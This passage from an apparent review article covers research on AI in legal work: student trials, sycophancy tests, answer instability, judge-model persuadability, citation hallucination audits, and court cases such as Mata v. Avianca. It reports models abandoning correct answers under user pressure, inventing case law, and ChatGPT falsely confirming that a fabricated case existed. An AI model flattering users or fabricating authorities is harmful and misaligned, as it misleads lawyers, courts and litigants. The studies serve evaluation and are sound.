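*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) then tested two newer tools, both from 2024: OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons before it answers, and Vincent AI, which searches legal sources. According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), 127 students from two law schools completed six assignments, and both tools substantially improved the quality of four. Productivity rose in five, with significant gains of 50% to 130%.

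This trial did not measure error detection. *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry, 2024), the trial's registration, lists productivity and quality as the outcomes. Schwarcz and colleagues did check the students' work for invented material and report that Vincent AI did not increase it. But a memorandum with one invented case may come from a student who missed the only one in the AI's output, or from a student who caught nine out of ten. To calculate error recovery, researchers have to know which mistakes were in the output the student read, as Cohen and colleagues did.

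*Building a Better Lawyer*, by Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, found that 206 law students needed 30% less time when AI highlighted legal complaints for them. This result has the same gap, because it doesn't show whether a student would notice if the software failed to highlight the decisive paragraph.

The successor to these trials came out in April 2026. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz gave about 100 law students a sequence of tasks, and half of the students had AI from the start while the others had it only at the end. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a consultant's account, adds that the AI was Gemini 2.5 Pro and that the problem concerned restrictions attached to personal property, a subject unfamiliar to most students.

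1. The students combined five sources into a statement of the legal rule. Those with AI scored 50% to 70% higher and finished sooner.
2. They answered six multiple-choice questions without AI or the sources. Early use of AI had not reduced their understanding.
3. They applied the rule to a client's case, again without AI. The students who had used AI earlier did better.
4. Everyone revised that last memorandum with AI in 20 minutes. Weaker drafts often improved, and some strong ones got worse.

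The third result is encouraging for those who worry that AI leaves lawyers unable to argue with it. A student who starts from a sound statement of the rule can presumably better challenge a bad application of it, although the trial did not test this.

The fourth comes closest to overreliance, because a student whose strong memorandum got worse had presumably accepted changes they should have rejected. But part of the decline may be statistical. Grades for legal writing vary from one marking to the next, so the drafts with the highest marks include some lucky ones, which would tend to score lower the second time even if the students changed nothing. The trial can't show how large this effect was, because every student revised with AI and there was no comparison group.

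All of these participants were students. Almost no studies have tested whether AI explanations help practising lawyers and judges catch mistakes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on AI in criminal courts, where the tools mainly estimate the risk that a defendant will offend again. They find that the tools have at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that much remains unknown about how judges respond to the advice. Because those tools output scores, the findings provide little evidence about how judges would respond to a page of legal reasoning.

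In the absence of such experiments, *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) argues from the nature of the technology that legal professionals should be very restrained in using it. It contends that fluent output encourages them to defer to the system, so the AI Act's rules on transparency and human oversight may remain largely formal. The LSAT result suggests that fluency does not always have this effect. The argument is stronger for invented authorities, because a reader cannot detect them by following the logic.

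### What law students say about checking

Catching an invented authority requires looking it up. John and colleagues surveyed 380 undergraduate law students in India about how often they check AI citations against a legal database. On a scale from 1 to 5, students who had seen fabricated citations several times averaged 4.2, while those who had never seen one averaged 2.8. Although 81.6% knew that submitting invented cases to an Indian court can lead to contempt proceedings, 71.1% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

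John and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that students start checking citations after a bad experience. The opposite explanation fits the numbers equally well, because a student who checks every citation will find more fabricated ones, while a student who never checks may have met many without knowing it. A survey at a single point in time cannot show which explanation is correct.

The answers are also self-reported, and the students know they ought to check citations, so the true rates of checking are probably lower. The students were volunteers who were easy for the researchers to reach, and may not be typical of Indian law students, let alone lawyers. The survey covered whether students compare citations with a database, which exposes cases that don't exist, but not whether they read the real cases closely enough to notice one that doesn't support the argument.

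## Tests of how AI answers hold up under questioning

A professional who doubts an AI's answer can object to it and see how the model responds. Suppose a model finds for Hanover because PAJ's notice was late. If a lawyer replies that under *Hernandez* only a material breach excuses the insurer, the model should change its answer. If the model instead found for PAJ and the lawyer replies that *Cutaia* excused an insurer after a harmless delay, the model should keep its answer and point out that the policy in *Cutaia* had different wording. The lawyer learns nothing from a model that changes its answer in both cases or in neither.

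Researchers call it sycophancy when a model adopts a user's view whether or not the view is right. A test that counts only how often a model abandons right answers can't distinguish good judgment from stubbornness, so a complete test also counts how often the model corrects wrong ones.

### The same objection in different forms

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, counted both for eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. They took multiple-choice questions on common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects, kept those on which two models disagreed, and used one model's answer as the objection to the other's. About half of the challenged answers were right, and whenever one was wrong, the objection contained the right answer.

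Some objections were user replies that asked the model to assess the other answer, shown with either its full reasoning or none. Others were casual remarks. In a separate test, the model received both answers in a single prompt and had to choose the more accurate one. The table shows averages for the eight models.

| Form of the objection | Right answers abandoned (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) |
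|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side | 31.1 | 55.7 |
| Reply with full reasoning | 45.2 | 66.4 |
| Reply with the answer only, for assessment | 16.4 | 31.7 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" | 42.5 | 64.5 |
| "The answer should be C" | 75.7 | 92.9 |

The side-by-side comparison separated right from wrong answers best, with a difference of 24.6 percentage points between the two columns. Seven of the eight models adopted the same fully reasoned objection more often when it came as a user's reply than when it appeared beside their own answer.

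The most persuasive form of reply was the flat assertion "The answer should be C", which contained no argument. Kim and Khashabi attribute its persuasiveness to its casual, confident style. Another possible explanation is that the formal replies asked for an assessment, while the assertion could be read as an instruction.

The quality of the argument had some influence. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 319 pairs of arguments, rating each argument out of 25. Fully reasoned objections scored on average 0.89 points higher than the models' own reasoning when the models gave way, and 2.58 points lower when they held firm.

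### What a changed answer is worth

These rates determine how much a questioner can learn from whether the model changes its answer. Suppose a model gives 200 answers, half of them right, and the questioner replies to each with "The answer should be C", where C is the correct option if the model was wrong and a wrong option if it was right. The model would correct about 93 wrong answers and abandon about 76 right ones. Only 55% of the 169 changed answers were wrong to begin with, so a change is weak evidence that the original answer was wrong. Of the 31 unchanged answers, 77% are right. An answer that the model keeps under strong pressure therefore deserves some extra trust, but these models kept few of their answers.

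With the side-by-side comparison, 64% of the answers that changed had originally been wrong, and 61% of those that stayed the same were right. Both rates are too low to rely on without checking the law.

Challenging every answer can also make a good model worse. Let a be the share of its first answers that are right, b the share of right answers it abandons and c the share of wrong answers it corrects. Accuracy improves only if:

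(1 − a) × c > a × b

With the side-by-side rates, this holds only if the model starts out right less than 64% of the time. A model that started at 90% would fall to about 68%. The real loss would probably be smaller, because Kim and Khashabi used questions on which models disagreed, and models should defend correct answers better on easier questions. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) recommends checking the break-even point before calling pushback harmful.

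### Good arguments for wrong answers

An opposing lawyer will usually offer reasons for disagreeing. In *Who Flips?* (2026), Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues had models argue for wrong answers in one to ten sentences. In a new session, they asked the question and, if the model answered correctly, showed it the argument. They told the model only that this reasoning supported another choice, without accusing it of a mistake. The 2,052 questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects.

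The seven models abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama-3.1-8B) of their right answers, and GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%. On average, a ten-sentence argument was hardly more effective than a single sentence. The rate varied far more by subject, averaging 20.9% in elementary mathematics and 74.7% in professional law, the third-highest of the 57 subjects. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that plausible counter-arguments are easier to construct where answers depend on interpretation.

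When the message added that the model itself had written the argument in an earlier session, all seven models gave way more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average. A lawyer who pastes in an old memorandum and tells the model "you wrote this last week" may therefore make it more likely to give way for a reason unrelated to the law. The models that were hardest to mislead also tended to write the most persuasive wrong arguments, so an objection drafted with a strong model may be convincing but wrong.

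The researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes. They also did not test whether the models correct wrong answers when given good arguments, so GPT-5.1's fairly low rate could reflect either good judgment or reluctance to change any answer.

### Objections with nothing in them

Questioners often doubt an answer without having a counter-argument. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compared objections that supply an answer with objections that don't. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, answered 200 trivia questions, 119 correctly. Tran then tried different follow-ups to the same first answers.

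| Follow-up | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Right answers broken (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 |
| "I think that's wrong" | 12 | 71 |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| States a plausible wrong answer | 1 | 77 |

(Some of the ten answers that broke when the user stated the right one may be scoring errors.)

The empty objection cut the model's accuracy from 59.5% to 30%. Starting a new conversation corrected none of the 81 errors. In four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, a retrieved sentence containing the right answer corrected 67% to 76% of the errors that remained after the question was repeated. Sentences without the answer corrected at most 12% by the main scoring method, and they made 22% to 70% of right answers wrong.

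Asking such a model "are you sure about the notice rule?" could therefore make it drop a correct answer. Giving it the text of *Hernandez* might lead it to correct a wrong one, but the model accepted false answers as readily as true ones, so its agreement does not show that what the questioner supplied is true. Likewise, in *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026), false legal sources misled models even though the prompt allowed the models to disregard misleading material.

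Tran's models gave short answers and weren't told to reason step by step, which probably matters a great deal. *Room to Reconsider* reports that when a model can't finish its reasoning, caving in and self-correction look like one general tendency to change answers. When the model has room to reason, the two become distinct, and self-correction is the larger effect.

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) also found that whether a model gave in depended heavily on how much effort it took to check the user's claim, and very little on the tactic the user chose to apply pressure. On hard puzzles, two models gave in to the user in 19.2% and 12.5% of cases, and both rates fell to zero with maximum reasoning.

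A model, like a human reader, can check a claim about PAJ's notice clause only if it has the policy, and a claim about later Texas decisions only if it has those decisions. More reasoning may therefore help less against false claims about documents the model doesn't have, although Yang and colleagues' puzzles don't test this.

### The same legal question twenty times

If a model changes its answer after an objection, the change means little if it would have happened anyway. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, wrote 500 questions based on US federal appeals that judges had decided two to one. Each question summarised the facts and the best arguments for both sides, and asked which party should win. They asked each model every question 20 times in identical words, with the randomness setting at its minimum.

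Across repeated runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, whose randomness setting is fixed and higher, did so on 14 of the 50 questions it received. All four models date from 2024. A model may be unstable even on a question it answered the same way 20 times, since a model that gives the other answer in one run out of ten would still have about a 12% chance of giving 20 identical answers.

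Suppose a model finds for PAJ in 14 runs out of 20, or 70%. The chance that two runs disagree is:

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

Asking the question again without objecting would have reversed the answer 42% of the time, so a lawyer who asked once, objected and got the opposite answer could be wrong to conclude that the objection had worked.

A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently in different runs. For example, one question depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary, and the models sometimes concluded that it did and sometimes that it didn't. As with GPT-4o's split decisions in the war-crimes appeal, a reader who saw only one answer would not know that the same model had also reached the opposite one.

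The three models in the main test mostly wavered on different questions, but they agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of answers and with the actual court on only 46% to 54%. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may have favoured one side, or that similar training leads the models to similar answers. In either case, a second model's agreement is weaker confirmation of an answer than it may seem.

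### Advocates before a judge model

Questions that divide judges have no agreed right answer, so a test can't count how often a model abandons one. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, instead measured how far a decision depends on who argued the case, which they call persuadability. A judge has to be open to argument, but a party should not lose just because the other side had a better advocate.

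The study used 15 appeals on which the judges had split, five each from US federal courts of appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each model wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, for a total of 1,200 arguments.

Suttle and Lillis ran about 24,000 trials of judge models, which are language models asked to decide a legal case. They tested 20 configurations that differed in size, reasoning setting and whether the weights were public. In each trial, the judge model read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, then named the winner. The two arguments were written by different advocates and presented in random order.

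Since chance determined which side each advocate represented, two equally persuasive advocates should each win about half of their trials. If they meet n times and win m₁ and m₂ of the trials:

persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

If one advocate wins 90 of 100 trials, persuadability is |90 − 10| / 200, or 0.40. The score ranges from 0 to 0.5, and adding 0.5 to it gives the stronger advocate's win rate, here 90%.

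Averaged over all pairs of advocates, persuadability ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of the time. (Suttle and Lillis give the upper figure as 71%, but their highest score, 0.2008, corresponds to 70%.) In the most uneven pairing, the stronger advocate won 63% to just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge model. For the six configurations of large commercial models, the range was 66% to 79%.

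Random variation can only raise this score, so the lowest averages make the effect look larger than it is. With about 100 trials for each pair, a judge model that tossed a coin would average around 0.04, so a score of 0.08 is closer to no effect than it appears.

### Why a low score is ambiguous

A judge model may have low persuadability because its decision depends on its own assessment of the case rather than on the advocates' arguments, or because it can't distinguish strong arguments from weak ones, so the better advocate gains no advantage. Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests to distinguish between these explanations.

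In one test, they repeated the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the order of the parties and arguments reversed, which should make no difference. In the other test, the judge model first decided the case from the facts alone, then read only GPT-5.1's argument for the opposite result. It received that argument either in a new prompt or as a reply to its own first decision. The table shows six of the 20 configurations.

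| Judge model | Average persuadability | Changed when order reversed (%) | Changed by one-sided argument, new prompt (%) | Changed by one-sided argument, as a reply (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro / 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 0.11 | 11 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.11 | 17 | 17 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 0.10 | 18 | 11 | 55 |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 0.19 | 16 | 76 | 59 |
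| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.12 | 35 | 75 | 90 |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 58 | 82 | 77 |

(Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro during the study, so the last three columns are for Gemini 3.1 Pro.)

GPT-5 nano had the lowest persuadability in the table, but reversing the order changed 58% of its decisions, roughly the rate expected from random choices. Most one-sided arguments also changed its decision. Gemini scored almost as low on persuadability but rarely changed its decision in any of the tests. A buyer who compared only persuadability scores could easily choose the worst judge model.

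Across all 20 configurations, reversing the order of the parties changed between 11% and 58% of the results. Three configurations consistently favoured the party presented first, and five favoured the party presented second.

Some of these changes are the ordinary instability that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer to a case 92% of the time, so two runs could disagree up to 15% of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08). That is more than the 11% of decisions that changed with the order. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same calculation gives 6%, well below the 18% that changed, so the order probably did affect its decisions.

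Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision five times as often when the opposing argument came as a reply to its own answer as when it came in a new prompt. Kim and Khashabi's results are consistent with this, but GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek changed their decisions less often when their first decision was included in the context. None of these tests included Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

Suttle and Lillis decline to say how persuadable a judge should be. Experienced human judges have not taken the same test, and they may also favour the better advocate.

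### Legal content, style and human opinion

A skilled advocate may win by raising a legal point the judge would have missed, which should improve the decision, or by presenting the same points more attractively, which may not. To compare these, Suttle and Lillis had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against a version of itself that had also seen a summary of the arguments from the real case. The legal content helped, but usually not by much. The informed version won more often in all eight pairings of advocate and judge model, with win rates from 51% to 68%.

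Suttle and Lillis also found that persuadability was lower for the Irish cases than for the American ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. They regard this as tentative evidence that legal content matters, on the assumption that models have more information about American law and can better identify a good argument about it. With only five cases from each jurisdiction, the difference could equally come from the particular cases.

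Among the judge models, Gemini 3 Pro tended to favour the advocate who made fewer separate arguments, while the Qwen models favoured the one who made more. Submissions that relied mainly on the wording of the law won more often than those that relied mainly on its purpose. Advocates may turn to purpose when the wording is against them, so the lower win rate doesn't mean purpose is a bad argument.

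Two law graduates then compared 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and chose the one in each pair that they thought more likely to persuade a judge. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models did. Neither rated GPT-4o lowest, although the judge models consistently found it the least persuasive. The judge models may therefore respond to something that lawyers don't value. But the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs (a kappa of 0.116), so their ratings are a poor standard for evaluating the judge models.

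### When the client's account becomes the premise

A model can also go wrong before anyone objects, by accepting the questioner's description of the problem. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 461 cases from Chinese and American court opinions. For each case, legal experts wrote one version of the facts as the client believes them and another as the court found them. A model playing the lawyer interviewed a simulated client, who knew only the client's version, for up to ten turns and then wrote a memorandum. A panel of LLM graders compared the memorandum with both versions. The graders agreed with legal experts on 95.5% of the 422 decisions the experts checked.

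The best of the 26 models, GPT-5.5, scored 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning. It identified 84% of the relevant facts but treated only 58% of them correctly. Correct treatment could mean, for example, noting that the client's belief lacked proof. Zhang and colleagues regard a large gap between these two percentages as a sign that a model has adopted the client's framing.

In a dispute over performance pay, the client believed that the employer had underpaid wages. Claude Opus 4.6 collected 95% of the facts but scored only 0.10 for its treatment of the facts and zero on the legal issues. It had built its analysis on the client's theory without first establishing whether any contract or policy entitled the client to the bonus. A reviewer would not have found this error by checking the memorandum against the interview notes, because everything in the memorandum had support in the interview.

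The gap is an imperfect measure of sycophancy, because a misunderstanding of employment law could also produce it. Running the same dispute with the employer as the client would separate the two explanations. If the model then adopted the employer's theory, its earlier conclusion came from the framing, but if it made the same legal mistake for both clients, it misunderstood the law.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how the simulated clients behaved. Models did worst with clients who deferred to the lawyer or were reluctant to talk. Clients who questioned and challenged the model got results much closer to those of cooperative clients.

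## What audits of legal tools and court records show

A professional doesn't have to argue with a model to test its answer. Most legal explanations cite authorities, and a lawyer can look these up without the model's help, so citations are the easiest part of an explanation to check. They can be wrong in three ways:

- The source does not exist. A memorandum for PAJ might cite a Texas decision that no court ever issued.
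- The source exists but does not support the claim. The memorandum might cite *Hernandez* for the rule that late notice never matters, when the case excuses only immaterial breaches.
- The source supports the claim but is outdated. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, give an example in which the research tool Lexis+ AI applied the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

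To notice an outdated authority, a reader has to check what courts and legislatures did later, not just read the source. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) adds other conditions, such as jurisdiction and the stage of the proceedings. A Kansas decision on late notice could be real, current and accurately described and still not bind a Texas court. A citation that passes all these checks may still have had no effect on the model's answer, as Sadhu and colleagues found when they swapped authorities.

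### Invented authorities

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether newer models still invent cases. They gave eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up the more than 8,000 citations in the output. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases.

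About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the GPT-4o releases of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. These rates leave out real cases that do not support the claim, so the full error rates are higher. Newer models also cite more cases per document. If a brief has 20 citations and each has an independent 6.57% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is:

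1 − (1 − 0.0657)²⁰ = 0.74

At the GPT-4o rate it would be 22%.

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested how well 21 models from 2025 or earlier recall legal authorities without a search tool. The models read legal questions based on 1,000 US court opinions and had to name the cases each opinion cited. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100. Low-scoring answers rarely expressed uncertainty, and for 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of these answers named a specific case.

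Chen and colleagues call such answers misleading. That is sometimes too harsh, because a sound precedent also counts as wrong if the court did not cite it. They then told three small open models not to guess. The share of low-scoring answers that named a specific case fell from 100% to 63% for Llama-3.1-8B but hardly changed for Mistral-7B. None of the three gave noticeably more correct citations.

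Models scored much better, between 67 and 96, when they were given a case and asked whether it was the right authority. But a model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 91 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70, so a high score may not require much knowledge of case law.

### When none of the candidates is right

A search tool gives a model real cases to choose from, but the right one may be missing. Demir (2026) simulated this in *Commit or Abstain?* using CaseHOLD, a dataset in which a model picks the holding that a court attributed to a cited case. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. Every question included the option "none of these".

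The table shows five of the ten models, tested in October 2026. Jev is a "decision model", a new type that returns a probability for each option and writes no text.

| Model | Chose a holding when none was right (%) | Chose "none" when a holding was right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 30 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86 | 2 |

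Most of these models are cheap, and Demir ran those that can reason at the lowest setting that still allowed reasoning, so GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 might do better. The error is still worrying for a reader, because the model attributes a real holding to a case that does not support it.

Comparing two models helped. Gemini alone chose a wrong holding in 18.4% of all the questions and needlessly chose "none" in 3.0%. When Demir accepted its answer only if a second decision model agreed, wrong holdings fell to 9.4%, but 12.7% of questions went to a person although the right holding was there. If a wrong citation costs k times as much as an unnecessary review, the second method is better when:

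9.4k + 12.7 < 18.4k + 3.0

This holds for any k above about 1.1. Few lawyers would put the cost of a wrong citation in a court filing that low.

### An error rate depends on the reference database

Automated audits look up each citation in a database and count the ones they cannot find, so an incomplete database can make real citations look invented. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026), four commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Amazon Nova Pro, answered 100 questions about Ukrainian law. Ovcharov checked the statutes they cited against a database of citations from Ukrainian court decisions, and 15% to 21% appeared to be invented. Ten weeks later the database had grown from about 467,000 citation records to 331 million, and the same answers had error rates of 0.1% to 1.1% when checked against it.

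The smaller database had simply missed the less common statutes. If a database contains a random share p of all citation records, the chance that it includes a statute that courts have cited n times is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a database holds one in every 600 records, a statute cited 3,000 times across all records has a 99% chance of appearing in it, but one cited 100 times has a 15% chance. A model that correctly cites a rarely used provision therefore looks less reliable than one that cites only well-known provisions. The four models also ranked differently on the two databases, though the differences between the models were too small to support either ranking.

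The larger database rejected only four citations. Two were certainly invented, including Article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at Article 193. One was a real article that no court in the database had cited. Ovcharov could not classify the fourth, which may have been repealed. A "not found" result can therefore mean that the source is invented or outdated, or that the database is incomplete.

Software that checks American briefs can also flag correct passages as errors. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked AI agents with search tools to find them. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found fewer errors (63%), but 76% of its flags were correct. False alarms would probably make up a larger share of flags in ordinary briefs, where errors are rarer.

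Many false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener, a free database of US opinions. The test included 132 correct citations that were missing from CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors and GPT-5 flagged 25%. GPT-5 also found only 53% of wrong page references, because many page numbers are available only in the paid databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. People without a subscription, including most litigants without lawyers, therefore have the most trouble checking an AI tool's output.

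### Commercial research tools

LexisNexis has advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its research tool. Magesh and colleagues used a stricter test, counting an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. By this test, the 2024 Lexis and Westlaw tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of more than 200 questions. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately.

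In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, a 2025 study of public defenders, one participant gives the example of asking an AI tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The tool might answer that the courts are split and cite a case with conditions for the defence. The answer sounds reasonable, but the case does not contain what the tool attributes to it.

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested Westlaw's and Lexis's survey tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 states. Westlaw AI answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%. Westlaw found 91% of the provisions in the answer key, but only half of its "yes" answers were right. Lexis found only 29% of the provisions. A Westlaw user would therefore mostly have to check the provisions the tool cites, while a Lexis user would have to search for laws it left out, which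 is harder because the answer doesn't point to them.

Both tools may be more accurate than measured. The answer key, which attorneys at the US Department of Labor had compiled over several months, missed some state laws. Afane and colleagues corrected for this only when they scored STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped develop, and its accuracy rose from 83% to 92%. Westlaw also limited each question to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the context.

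Vals AI's *Industry Reports* give better results for other products. In July 2025, three specialist legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT answered about 200 questions from law firms, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. The specialist tools and ChatGPT both averaged about 80% for accuracy, but the specialist tools scored 6 points higher than ChatGPT for the quality of their sources. Lawyers working without generative AI scored 69% overall, and the AI products scored 74% to 78%.

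Vals AI let companies withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. The published scores may therefore be better than the market's as a whole. No test has put the same questions to the same commercial products in both 2024 and 2026, so the improvement since Magesh and colleagues' study is hard to measure.

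Errors also become harder to spot as they get rarer within an answer. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight research systems that retrieve legal texts before answering. In the most reliable one, which used GPT-5, only 1.5% of the claims about the GDPR lacked support. But an answer contained about 18 claims on average, and 20% of the answers had at least one unsupported claim. A reader would have to check all 18 to find it. (The figures are rough. For some systems the paper reports more answers with contradicted claims than with unsupported or contradicted claims combined, which its definitions rule out.)

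### Asking the chatbot whether its cases are real

The best-known court challenge to an AI's citations is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided by a federal court in New York in 2023. Roberto Mata had sued Avianca, an airline, over an injury on a flight. His lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the airline's lawyers reported that they could not find the cases.

One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases, *Varghese*, was real. ChatGPT's output stated that it was and that Westlaw and LexisNexis had it. Schwartz also asked whether the other cases were fake and got a similar assurance. When the judge ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions, they filed text that ChatGPT had generated. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

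Schwartz asked the system that had produced the citation to confirm it, but a model can generate a false confirmation as easily as a false citation. Searching for *Varghese* in a legal database would have shown that the case did not exist. A careful reading might also have exposed the invented opinion. The judge called its legal analysis "gibberish", and its facts change from a wrongful-death claim to a complaint about a passenger who was refused boarding.

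### An expert who could not explain the tool

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York court had to decide whether a trustee had mismanaged a trust. An expert witness who calculated the trust's losses testified that he had used Microsoft Copilot to check his figures. He could not remember what he had typed into it, name the sources it had used or explain how it had arrived at its output.

The judge then asked Copilot, on three court computers, what $250,000 invested in a particular fund in 2004 would have been worth in 2021. The answers were about $949,000, $948,000 and $951,000. They differed by well under 1%, but the judge took the variation as a reason to doubt Copilot's reliability as a source of evidence. He also asked whether its calculations were reliable enough for court. The output included a recommendation that experts verify them, but this expert had used Copilot to verify his own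 calculations.

In *Weber*, the court held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, so that a hearing can decide whether it is admissible. The judge also found other faults in the expert's calculation, so the AI problem alone did not decide the issue. The proposed federal Rule 707 would not have covered this case, because the draft applied to machine output offered without an expert. In *Weber*, an expert was available for questioning but still could not account for the output.

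### Requests for prompts

The expert in *Weber* had lost his prompt, but a party may also keep its prompts and refuse to give them to a challenger. Two federal decisions in February 2026 reached different results on whether AI records are protected from disclosure.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employer asked a former employee, who was representing herself, for all material about her use of AI in the lawsuit. A magistrate judge in Michigan denied the request because he considered the material work product, meaning preparation for litigation that the other side normally cannot see. In *United States v. Heppner*, a judge in New York held that prosecutors could use documents that a fraud defendant had created with Claude. The judge reasoned that the defendant had acted without instructions from his lawyers and that Claude was not a lawyer to whom he could speak in confidence.

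Both disputes were about a person's private preparation, so they don't settle whether a party can obtain the prompt behind an expert's figures or a court's decision. Linna and Linna's argument for disclosure is much stronger for those prompts.

### Judges' own use of AI

In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out errors. One of them, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey, had refused to dismiss an investor lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. A lawyer for the company wrote to him that the opinion misstated the outcomes of several cases and contained quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited.

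In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in public schools. The state's lawyers noted that his order named parties who were not in the case and quoted words that were not in the law. Wingate replaced the order. When the state asked him to explain what had happened and to restore the original to the public record, he refused and called the mistakes clerical.

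In October, after Senator Chuck Grassley asked both judges about AI, Neals replied that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate that a law clerk had used Perplexity. The lawyers in both cases had got the rulings withdrawn without this information, by comparing the text with the cases and the law. This supports the view that reasons can be challenged on their merits, whatever produced them. But if the quotations had been accurate and the AI had influenced the result in some other way, the lawyers would have had no evidence to cite.

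### What the case counts include

Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar, keeps a public database of court matters involving AI-generated errors. According to Demir, it listed 2,203 matters on 19 October 2026, including 1,264 from 2026. In 933, or 42%, somebody had cited a real authority for a claim it did not support. Specialist tools are among the causes. In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, decided in October 2026, the person who wrote several court filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

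These counts cannot provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings relied on AI. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database generally covers only matters in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. An error enters the database if an opponent or judge notices it, the court addresses it in a decision and somebody reports that decision. The database therefore omits errors that nobody noticed, errors that lawyers corrected before filing and errors in disputes that settled. The recent growth in cases may reflect more AI use, more checking or both.

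The records probably also undercount subtle errors relative to invented cases. Opponents will complain at once if they cannot find a case, but they have to read a real case closely to see that it does not support the claim. Such a database would not normally include an argument that cites sound authorities but omits the decisive one.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

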